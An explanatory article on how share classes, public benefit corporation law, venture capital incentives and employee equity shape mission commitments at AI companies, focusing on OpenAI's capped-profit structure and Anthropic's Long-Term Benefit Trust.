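# Investors, Employee Shareholders and Mission Commitments in AI Companies

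## How shares divide money, votes and control

Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies have promised to put safety or public benefit ahead of profit while also raising money from investors and paying staff partly in shares. The best-documented cases are OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and makes the Claude models. Each company has a mission guardian, a person or body with power over the company whose job is to serve its stated mission rather than its shareholders' returns. OpenAI's guardian is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. What these guardians can do depends a good deal on ordinary corporate law and on the terms on which investors and employees hold their shares.

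A share carries economic rights and voting rights. Economic rights entitle stockholders to a portion of any dividends, of the proceeds if the company is sold, and of whatever remains after debts if it closes. Voting rights let them elect the board of directors and approve mergers and changes to the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document. The board, rather than the stockholders, runs the company, mostly by hiring and dismissing the chief executive and approving large decisions.

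In the simplest company, every share carries one vote and an equal claim on the money, so whoever supplies the most capital ends up in control. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and most large American companies, lets a company separate votes from economic rights. Nonvoting stock carries economic rights but no votes, except where the law requires them. Conversely, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the LTBT's shares elect a majority of the board but have no claim on the money. A company can also cap investors' returns, as OpenAI did for its early investors.

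### Common and preferred stock

Founders and employees usually hold common stock. Investors in a private company usually buy preferred stock, which carries additional rights. The main financial one is the liquidation preference, a right to collect a set amount from a sale or closure before common stockholders collect anything. In the usual "non-participating" form, according to Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, the investor receives either an agreed multiple of the original investment or what the shares would bring if converted to common stock, whichever is greater.

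Startup Company Lawyer's *Why do preferred stockholders have odd economic incentives upon a sale* (2008) gives an example in which investors have bought 10 million preferred shares at $1 each, and founders and staff hold 10 million common shares. Each group owns half the shares, but if a buyer offers $15 million, the investors take their $10 million first and the common stockholders divide the remaining $5 million, or 50 cents a share. The table also covers other prices and "participating" preferred stock, whose holders take their money back and then share in the rest.

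| Sale price | Non-participating: investors / common | Participating: investors / common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $8 million | $8 million / nothing | $8 million / nothing |
| $15 million | $10 million / $5 million | $12.5 million / $2.5 million |
| $20 million | $10 million / $10 million | $15 million / $5 million |
| $30 million | $15 million / $15 million | $20 million / $10 million |

Startup Company Lawyer (2007) notes that founders and employees favor non-participating preferred stock, and the table shows why. At sale prices between $10 million and $20 million, non-participating investors always receive $10 million, while the common stockholders' share rises from nothing to $10 million. Within that range, investors have no financial reason to hold out for a better offer, though employees do. Morrison Foerster mentions that a large preference can also leave employees so unlikely to receive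 anything that they stop working to raise the value of their shares.

This matters most when a company sells for little more than it raised. If a company is worth many times what investors put in, they do better by converting to common shares, and they then gain and lose alongside the employees.

### Board seats, vetoes and dilution

Preferred stock often gives its holders more influence than their share of the votes would, such as the right to elect a director of their own. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, often take such seats and have close relationships with management. An investor's director owes duties to the company and all its stockholders, and may not simply follow the investor's orders. A smaller or more cautious investor may settle for a board observer, who attends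 meetings and reads the papers but has no vote. The observer can bring the investor information and argue its case without having a director's legal duties.

Investors also bargain for vetoes. A company may need their consent to sell itself, change its certificate of incorporation or issue shares that rank ahead of theirs. A veto doesn't let investors choose the chief executive or set a release date, but they can threaten to withhold consent to gain leverage in other matters. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes a mild version from before Anthropic's stock market listing. Preferred stockholders elected one of seven directors, and if that director did not approve certain new share issues, such as a new employee option plan, protections against dilution took effect. Under earlier versions of the certificate, certain decisions needed approval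 from either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. Some of these rights are in private agreements, so a public certificate may not show all of them.

Dilution is the fall in a holder's percentage when the company issues new shares. Someone with 10 of 100 shares owns 10%, but after the company sells 25 more, the same 10 shares are 8%. The holder may still be richer if the new money raised the company's value by more than enough to offset the smaller percentage. The holder's share of the votes falls in the same way, with no offsetting gain. A founder or nonprofit that relies on a plain majority of shares will lose control if the company keeps selling shares to raise capital, and AI companies have needed a great deal of capital. Special share classes prevent this by fixing the founder's or nonprofit's power by rule, so that issuing new shares does not reduce it.

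### What directors owe, and who can hold them to it

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors must seek to maximize the company's long-term value for its stockholders. They may treat employees well or spend money on safety, but legally only as a means to that end. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a careful decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. The exception is a sale of control, when the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 *Revlon* ruling requires directors to seek the highest price reasonably available. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, but his bid was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their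 duties.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public benefit. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

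Until July 2026 this rule had produced almost no case law on what directors owe when control changes hands, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). The court then decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which concerned MPower Financing, a student lender and PBC that ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its existing lenders offered financing that would raise their combined holding of its common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors took advice, looked for other offers and accepted. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not done enough to find a better deal, and lost. According to Greco and Guarnera's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the court held that the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price does not bind PBC directors,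 because it contradicts their duty to balance. It then applied a protection in the PBC statute, under which directors satisfy their duties if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for a better price, not how it weighed the other two interests that PBC directors must balance.

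PBC status lets directors accept less money for the sake of a mission, but it does not ensure that anyone can make them do so. The board decides how much weight to give each interest (Ropes & Gray, *Insights from Experience Acquiring Public Benefit Corporations*, 2023), and the statute sets no minimum for the mission. Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring plan, objected that PBC directors, unlike those of a charity, have no primary duty to advance the mission. A director can own a fortune in company stock and still count as disinterested when balancing the mission against other interests, because stock ownership alone does not create a conflict of interest in such decisions.

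The people whom the mission is supposed to protect cannot sue to enforce it unless the stockholders specifically grant them that right, according to JD Supra's *Liability Considerations for Delaware*. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Without such a grant, only stockholders can enforce the duty to balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. Open Casebook notes that an ordinary corporation has no such minimum for derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf.

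For a company listed on a national exchange, the minimum holding needed to sue is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the size of the AI companies, $2 million is far less than 2%. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives about 13.4 billion shares at $88.30 each, which made 2% of Anthropic worth roughly $24 billion two days after its listing. A $2 million holding took fewer than 23,000 shares. A listing therefore extends the ability to sue from a few very large holders to modest funds and many employees.

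Stockholders with standing to sue may lack a motive, because a suit claiming that the board neglected safety in favor of profit asks the court to reduce the value of their own shares. They also have little information to work from. A PBC must report on its public benefit only every two years and only to its stockholders, unless its own rules demand more, and its board picks the objectives and the standards of measurement. The law professor Michael Dorff calls such statutes good tools for reinforcement but poor ones for enforcement. Joo (2026), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, agrees but is more pessimistic about the implications. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that some scholars consider the form nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary corporations who consider other people's interests. That view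 seems about right for everyday decisions about research, spending and product releases, but it goes too far for a sale of control, where *Drakes Landing* shows a clear difference. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that PBC status could still lead some investors to discount the stock.

### Why venture funds want growth and an exit

A venture fund raises money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy families and buys stakes in young companies. It has to return cash to its investors, usually within about ten years, and its managers typically keep around a fifth of the profit. A stake in a private company is hard to sell piece by piece, so the fund needs an exit, either a sale of the company or a stock market listing.

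Most of the investments disappoint. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. Six fail, three return the original money and one returns $400 million, for a total of $430 million. Now suppose every company had chosen a more careful strategy, so that only three failed and six returned their money, but the winner returned just $100 million. The fund would end with $160 million, even though seven of its companies would have survived in some form instead of four. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* likewise concludes that funds hoping for one or two "home runs" have an incentive to encourage high-risk strategies.

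Delay also lowers the fund's return, from about 23% a year if the $430 million arrives seven years after it invested to about 16% if it arrives after ten. A company that postpones a product or a listing for safety can therefore reduce its backers' returns considerably, even if it loses no value in the end. Venture investors also oversee managers and bring expertise, and a fund that expects an accident to ruin its one winner has reason to ask about safety, but it has no similar reason to worry about harm that the company never pays for.

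### How staff are paid in shares

Young companies pay in equity because they have little cash. The most common forms are stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met, which in a private company often include a stock market listing or a sale of the company. Some companies instead grant a claim on profits, such as OpenAI's former profit participation units (PPUs).

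Options magnify gains and losses. If an option lets its holder buy a share for $50 and the share is worth $100, the option is worth $50 if exercised now. If the share price falls 5% to $95, that value falls 10% to $45. The holder loses nothing further once the share price drops below $50, so a gamble is more attractive to them than to someone who owns shares.

Employees gain full ownership of their shares over a vesting schedule, commonly four years with nothing vesting during the first. Those who leave early forfeit their unvested shares, so a fast-rising share price gives them a reason to stay. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Companies usually address this with a tender offer, an organized sale in which shareholders, often employees, sell to investors at a set price. The company generally decides when to hold the sale, who may take part and how much each person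 may sell. In a tender offer that closed in February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell shares to the venture firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

A listing creates a public market, but the banks that arrange it usually require a lock-up, a period in which insiders may not sell, to keep a large number of sales from pushing down the price. The traditional lock-up ends on a single day, often after six months, while Anthropic's releases shares in stages. MarketWatch counts up to 315 million shares that current and former staff, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell on the first day of trading in November 2026. Four batches of 303 million to 353 million follow between December 15 and February 2, and 1.7 billion more after the annual results. The price may fall before holders sell. The stock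 opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 two days later. At Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, shares fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had held on, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

### An employee's decision about a delay

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees paid only a salary prefer a stable employer, while those whose equity gives them a large stake in future profits will favor riskier, more profitable choices.

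An engineer holds $4 million of vested shares in an AI company worth $20 billion. Colleagues who work on safety propose delaying a new model by several months. The delay would lower the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, but a competitor would win customers, cutting the company's value by 5%. There would be no conflict if the delay cost the company nothing or improved its reputation enough to make up for the loss. The accident would cost 200 million members of the public $1,000 each, or $200 billion in total. In the simplest case, it would not lower the company's share price.

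The delay is worthwhile for everyone taken together, because it costs shareholders $1 billion and removes a 1% chance of losing $200 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion. The engineer bears $200,000 of the cost and, as one of the 200 million people, gets $10 of the benefit. Nearly all the risk of going ahead falls on people who own no stock and could not sue under the current PBC statute.

An employee need not be a saint to support the delay anyway. If the choice were hers alone, she would be giving up $200,000 to spare strangers an expected $2 billion. In practice, nobody knows that the risk is 1% and not 0.001%, and the $200,000 gives her a motive to believe the smaller estimate. One employee also doesn't usually decide the outcome. If her support has a 1 in 100 chance of changing it, that support costs her only $2,000 in expectation, but the small chance also weakens her sense of responsibility.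 The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose theory *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on, use this effect to explain why well-meaning shareholders in a large public company, whose individual choices seem to make no difference, sell to a bidder who will make it do harm.

The delay costs the engineer less if she has already sold shares. If she sold half in an earlier tender offer, it costs her $100,000, and if she sold everything, it costs her nothing except on future grants. If a tender offer is due next month, the delay matters more to her, because announcing it now would lower the price just as she hopes to sell. If a lock-up prevents her from selling, the whole $200,000 remains at stake.

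A binding pledge to donate shares shifts part of the loss to the charity. Anthropic's founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth. If the engineer has made the same commitment with her shares, she loses $40,000 and the charity loses $160,000. She may or may not find that easier to accept. Someone who believes the donation would save lives can care about the charity's loss as much as her own, and can oppose the delay with a clear conscience.

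Suppose, finally, that an accident would make the shares worthless. Without the delay, she has a 98% chance of keeping $4 million, which is worth $3.92 million on average. With the delay, she has a 99% chance of keeping $3.8 million, worth about $3.76 million, so the delay still costs her about $158,000. Even a delay that removed the entire 2% risk would leave her worse off on average. She would break even only if the delay lowered the risk by about five percentage points, for example from 6% to 1%. She can lose at most $4 million, and all the shareholders together can lose at most $20 billion, a tenth of the harm. An employee whose savings are all in one company may fear ruin more than these averages suggest, and so be more careful than a venture fund with nine other investments.

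Companies could try to close the gap by tying pay to safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers performance share units, which deliver more or fewer shares after about three years depending on whether the company has met set goals. An extra $200,000 in shares, awarded if the company meets the safety standard behind the delay, would cancel the engineer's loss. But someone would have to measure safety, and that person would have great power over colleagues' pay. The harm might also appear long after the three years, and staff would be unlikely to accept shares that took decades to vest.

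## Early attempts to limit investors' claims, 2014 to 2022

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind began in London in 2010 with the aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Its early investors included the venture firm Founders Fund and the entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. Google bought the company in January 2014. A Google spokeswoman confirmed the purchase but would not give the price or other terms, according to the AFP report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Press estimates ranged from $400 million to $650 million. The sale paid out the investors and left Google with all the voting and economic rights.

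Google also agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of its AI. Neither company confirmed this at the time, and according to The Guardian, the public learned of it from a leak to The Information. Senior DeepMind staff later acknowledged that the board existed, but the company would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met, so its effect is unknown. The board might have influenced Google in private, but no published agreement let it overrule Google.

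DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Most of what is known about the talks comes from a May 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report that relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. According to The Verge's summary, the founders suggested a nonprofit legal structure because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) mentions a partial spin-out as another option. Google reportedly replied that independence made little sense given how much money it had invested in DeepMind. It ended the talks in late April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives became responsible for reviewing DeepMind's work.

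By then the founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave. Google owned DeepMind and was covering its large losses. OpenAI tried to limit investors' power before taking their money, when a company has a better chance of doing so.

### Why OpenAI needed investors

Musk feared that Google would control the first AGI. In December 2015 he, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit, "not organized for the private gain of any person," in the words of its articles of incorporation. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups. Emails listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a catalog of exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show that Altman had first thought of paying researchers partly in Y Combinator stock. This would make their financial upside "uncorrelated to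 what they build," so an engineer with such shares would lose nothing if OpenAI delayed a model. Musk objected in November 2015 that the stock "muddies the alignment of incentives," although that month he also suggested letting staff convert cash pay into shares of Y Combinator or of his rocket company, SpaceX.

Donations soon looked too small for OpenAI's needs. Its tax returns list about $13 million in revenue for 2016 and $33 million for 2017, mostly from gifts and grants. In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever worried that the data center they needed would alone cost $100 million. The founders discussed starting a for-profit company, and one draft gave Musk 51.2% of it and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. Musk also wanted to appoint four directors and to control the company at the start. Brockman and Sutskever told him they were afraid he would never give up that control.

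Musk had already paused his quarterly $5 million donation in August, and the talks broke down in September. He left the board the following February. OpenAI says it rejected his terms because giving one person control over its technology would have contradicted its mission. OpenAI is a litigant, but the 2017 emails support much of its account. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who invested soon afterward, told Fortune (2026) that Musk had held the team "hostage" and that Altman had to look for money elsewhere.

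Some of the people involved worried about taking investors' money. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that investors in a for-profit OpenAI "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions." He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding it from Tesla's revenue, which would have left OpenAI in much the same position as DeepMind at Google.

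In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company named OpenAI LP, saying it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff in the coming years. It had in mind "on the order of $10 billion," according to NBC News' *A nonprofit on top, billions below*. At the 2017 rate of donations, raising that much would have taken about 300 years.

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share in the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. They all signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. The first investors included Khosla's firm and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, on terms that Fortune (2019) reported were undisclosed.

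### What investors agreed to

In August 2018, Altman sent Musk a term sheet summarizing the proposed investment. A purple box at the top contained a warning that investors could lose all their money and would be wise to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation," since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world." OpenAI might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could spend all its cash on research. The nonprofit's directors owed their duties only to the nonprofit. Unlike stockholders in an ordinary Delaware corporation, OpenAI's limited partners had agreed in advance that the directors might sacrifice the partners' returns to the mission.

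People read the document very differently. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it would be hard to claim that the investors were not focused on returns. Musk testified in 2026 that he had not read all of it, that it was apparently four pages long, and that he did not mind a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm (The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?* (2026)). Khosla invested $50 million, twice as much as he had ever risked on a first investment, at a valuation of $1 billion. *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that he sent his fund's investors a letter apologizing for how foolhardy the investment looked.

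Birchall's reading and Khosla's letter both make sense because OpenAI capped the first round's returns at 100 times the investment. Even if an investor saw a 98% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of reaching the cap, the expected payout would be twice the investment, whereas a donor would get no money back.

OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later caps to be lower, since later investors took less risk. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post collecting public statements on the subject, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now," apparently for new investments. Consistent with this, Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 gave a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The "profit cap"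 post also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, so it would limit returns only on an investment that grew even faster.

### Who got paid, and in what order

OpenAI could first spend as much as it wanted on research. If money was left and its directors chose to distribute some, investors and employees received it until they reached their caps, and the nonprofit owned everything beyond that. In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Sutskever said that once OpenAI had paid investors and employees what it owed them, it would become a nonprofit again.

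The investors would also be paid in a set order. Fortune (2023) called this a "waterfall," in which each group receives money only after the group above it has received what it is owed. Under the terms of the early 2023 financing, OpenAI would first return the original investment of its "first close partners," probably its earliest backers, and then send most of its profits to Microsoft for a time.

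An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion under the cap. If the stake would have returned 50 times the investment without a cap, the investor would get the full $500 million and the nonprofit would get nothing. If it would have returned 150 times the investment, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million. The last column of the table shows how the same returns would be split under a cap of seven times the investment, close to Microsoft's.

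| Return without a cap | 100-times cap: investor / nonprofit | 7-times cap: investor / nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times ($50 million) | $50 million / nothing | $50 million / nothing |
| 50 times ($500 million) | $500 million / nothing | $70 million / $430 million |
| 150 times ($1.5 billion) | $1 billion / $500 million | $70 million / $1.43 billion |
| 1,000 times ($10 billion) | $1 billion / $9 billion | $70 million / $9.93 billion |

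The columns are not quite comparable, because later investors paid a much higher price and had less chance of making 50 times their money. Still, the nonprofit controlled the company but was last in line for its profits, rather like common stockholders behind a very large liquidation preference.

### How OpenAI paid its staff

OpenAI said it wanted to offer employees "startup-like equity." A nonprofit has no stock to give, so OpenAI gave them profit participation units (PPUs), a claim on the partnership's future profits. Sherwood News compares PPUs to the "profits interests" that some partnerships and limited liability companies use to let staff share in growth. Unlike a restricted stock unit or an option, a PPU did not lead to owning a share, and it gave employees no vote on who ran the company. Its growth was also capped, reportedly at ten times its value when granted.

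OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which set the terms for a company that held employees' interests, used a conventional vesting schedule, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest in monthly installments over the next three. On a $2 million grant, $500,000 would vest after the first year and about $42,000 each month after that. With a cap of ten times, the whole grant could pay at most $20 million.

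Employees could turn PPUs into cash only if OpenAI distributed profits or arranged a tender offer. OpenAI had no profits and no duty to distribute any, and the Aestas agreement barred employees from transferring their units without the company's consent. Although a PPU was formally a share of profits that might never come, its value in practice depended on what the next investor would pay, so employees had much the same interest in a rising valuation as they would have had with ordinary shares. The cap made little difference to employees whose units had only doubled or tripled in value.

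### Directors with financial ties

The nonprofit's board had to decide when the mission should cost investors money, so OpenAI let only a minority of directors hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote when the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, and OpenAI counted every decision about payouts as such a conflict. The board had eight members in March 2019, so no more than three could have stakes, and at least five would be left to decide, for example, whether to pay $1 billion to investors and employees or spend it on safety research.

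Three of the eight directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. Altman had told Musk in 2018 that he expected to take no equity because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted." He said he might want some if OpenAI ended up building something valuable that wasn't AGI. As a director without a stake, he could vote on payouts, even though as chief executive he depended on investors for OpenAI's next funding round.

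The outside directors were Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis. Hoffman had the clearest ties to investors. His foundation had put money into the first round, and he sat on Microsoft's board. OpenAI did not say whether it would treat a foundation's stake as its founder's own. Because the foundation was a charity, he did not stand to get rich from the investment, but he had backed it and had reason to want it to succeed. In 2022, while still a director, Hoffman co-founded a competitor, Inflection AI. Sutskever wrote to Altman that he felt betrayed. In his reply, Altman credited Hoffman with supporting OpenAI when nobody else would and helping to secure the first Microsoft deal.

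Zilis worked for Musk, a donor who had turned down an offer of equity, and was close to him. When he left the board in February 2018, she asked whether he wanted her to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing," and he said yes. Karnofsky came from philanthropy and appears to have had the opposite sympathies. According to Altman, whose account Zilis passed on to Musk, Karnofsky had been annoyed by the move toward a for-profit and may have offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

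OpenAI's rule dealt with the simplest conflict of interest, a director voting to pay herself. It did not cover directors who were loyal to a donor, sat on an investor's board or held a stake in a competitor. However, investors could not appoint their own directors, as preferred stockholders often do. The venture firms that later bought in through tender offers got no board seats either, according to Fortune, and the profit-sharing arrangement gave them no formal influence.

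### How much difference the cap could make

The strongest argument for the cap is that it raised money donors were not going to give while reserving the largest gains for the public. Altman told Musk in 2022 that OpenAI had seen no alternative, given how much capital it needed. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps totaled about $272 billion. If OpenAI had eventually generated $1 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received about 73%. If AGI made the company worth $30.9 trillion, a figure Zvi takes from a calculation based on the economist Anton Korinek's models, investors and employees together would have received less than 1%.

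The same estimate shows that the cap did little for the public in the event of ordinary success. A company that generated $200 billion would have been one of the best investments in history, and nearly all the money could have gone to investors and staff. In the earlier venture fund example, the winning company returned 40 times its cost, so a cap of 100 times would not have reduced that return. When OpenAI LP was announced, TechCrunch complained that an organization created to be free of the need for financial returns would now make decisions "very much informed by that need."

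OpenAI came closer to the limit than had seemed likely. Ignoring dilution, Khosla's $50 million, invested at a $1 billion valuation, would reach its $5 billion cap when the company was worth $100 billion. In February 2024, less than five years after the announcement, the tender offer to Thrive Capital valued OpenAI at $80 billion.

An investor's incentives also depend on how close their returns are to the cap. If a first-round stake of $10 million would otherwise return 50 times its cost, a delay that lowers the company's value by 5% costs the investor $25 million, the same as without a cap. If the stake would otherwise return 150 times its cost, the delay costs $75 million, but the nonprofit bears all of it and the investor still collects $1 billion. Investors who are confident of reaching the cap therefore have much less reason to resist caution.

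Capped investors also have less reason to gamble. Suppose a company can choose between a strategy that is sure to return 80 times the investment and one with a 20% chance of returning 500 times and an 80% chance of returning nothing. The gamble returns 100 times on average, so an uncapped investor who cares only about averages would take it. If returns are capped at 100 times, the gamble is worth only 20 times on average to the investor, who would much prefer the safe strategy. But most decisions in a young company are more like a choice between a sure 8 times and a 10% chance of 100 times. The cap doesn't affect that choice because neither return exceeds it, and the investor would still prefer the gamble, which returns 10 times on average.

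Because the cap limited only the total amount investors could make, even those sure to reach it would prefer to do so sooner. That was the only way left to raise their annual return.

Finally, the cap could last only as long as the agreements that contained it. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes." In October 2025 it replaced the capped claims with ordinary stock, which has no limit on returns, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

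## Anthropic's early investors and its independent trust, 2021 to mid-2026

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, which had capped its investors' returns. At Anthropic, they limited investors' votes instead. Much of the money Anthropic raised in its first years bought non-voting shares, and the founders planned for trustees with no financial stake to choose a growing part of the board.

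### Three rounds of funding

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had backed DeepMind, led Anthropic's first large round, a $124 million Series A, in May 2021. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit. Tallinn and Moskovitz had both given money to reduce the risks of advanced AI, so they were more likely than an ordinary venture fund to accept a company that might put safety ahead of returns.

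The Series A documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Later investors could therefore know that outsiders would eventually choose some of the directors. The mission in the 2021 certificate of incorporation, or charter, committed Anthropic to developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026), but later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

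Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's $580 million Series B in April 2022. About $500 million of it came from FTX and its affiliates, which received nonvoting stock. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. The bankruptcy estate held nearly 8% of Anthropic, which it sold in two parts in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund.

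Anthropic raised most of its early money from Bankman-Fried, who turned out to be a fraudster, but his shares carried no votes and gave him no formal control. If they had carried votes, he and then the estate could have used them in board elections and in any vote on the trust's powers. The estate's job was to raise cash for FTX's creditors, and it had no reason to care about Anthropic's mission.

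In May 2023 the venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million Series C, in which Google and Salesforce also invested. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark, joined the board. When the round closed, Anthropic amended its charter to create a board seat that Series C and later investors would fill. It also created Class T stock, through which the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects directors.

### What the investors' director could block

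Razavi had one vote, like any other director, but by March 2025 Anthropic had strengthened her position with a special approval rule. Certain matters, listed in a private agreement with investors, needed either her approval or that of 61% of the directors. Anthropic had designed the trust to choose three directors on a board of five, or 60%, so on those matters the three would have needed the support of either Razavi or the director elected by the common stockholders. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the trust, or 57%, which was also one vote short of the threshold.

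Razavi could not veto anything alone, because five of the other six directors could act without her. But she could stop the trust's directors from making a decision that they would otherwise have carried by a simple majority. The list was private, so outsiders could not tell whether it included decisions as important as dismissing the chief executive.

The charter of September 2026 kept her protections against dilution but not this rule, as loops found.

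### How the trust works

Anthropic's argument for the trust starts with harm to outsiders. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms with a company, but members of the public who might suffer from an AI accident have no contract with it. PBC status lets directors consider those people but does not make directors answer to them, so Anthropic created what it called "a different kind of stockholder."

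The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees must use their powers for a stated purpose, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain that this purpose mirrors the company's own and requires the trustees to see that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. They helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so their account is well informed but not independent. By their account, the trustees must balance the same interests as the directors they elect, which is a weaker duty to the mission than the one at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors owed nothing to investors.

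The trust has five trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and those in office elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The short terms make it easier for trustees to replace a colleague who does little work, but also one who is merely inconvenient.

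The trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could urge those directors to vote against the release and replace any who refused, but they could not forbid it themselves. Anthropic's example of their role was ensuring that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. It did not expect the trustees to get involved in ordinary commercial strategy.

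The charter requires Anthropic to give the trustees advance notice of certain steps, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model. They must have five days' notice of a transfer of stock carrying half the votes. They can also request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

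A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue negligent trustees, so Delaware lets the trust agreement give that right to others. Anthropic's agreement gives it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. It does not give it to the people the trust is meant to protect, who also cannot sue to enforce the duties of PBC directors.

### How the trust got its majority

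Anthropic phased in the trust's power over several years. It argued that a young company works better with simple governance and that it might need to correct the trust's experimental design. The trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The last step would come on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

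Because investors' money brought Anthropic to the $6 billion early, the trust became entitled to a majority in November 2024, two and a half years sooner than it otherwise would have. This power was meant to restrain investors' influence. The November date implies that the board made its determination around March 2024, when Amazon invested another $2.75 billion.

The trustees were slower to use their rights than to acquire them.

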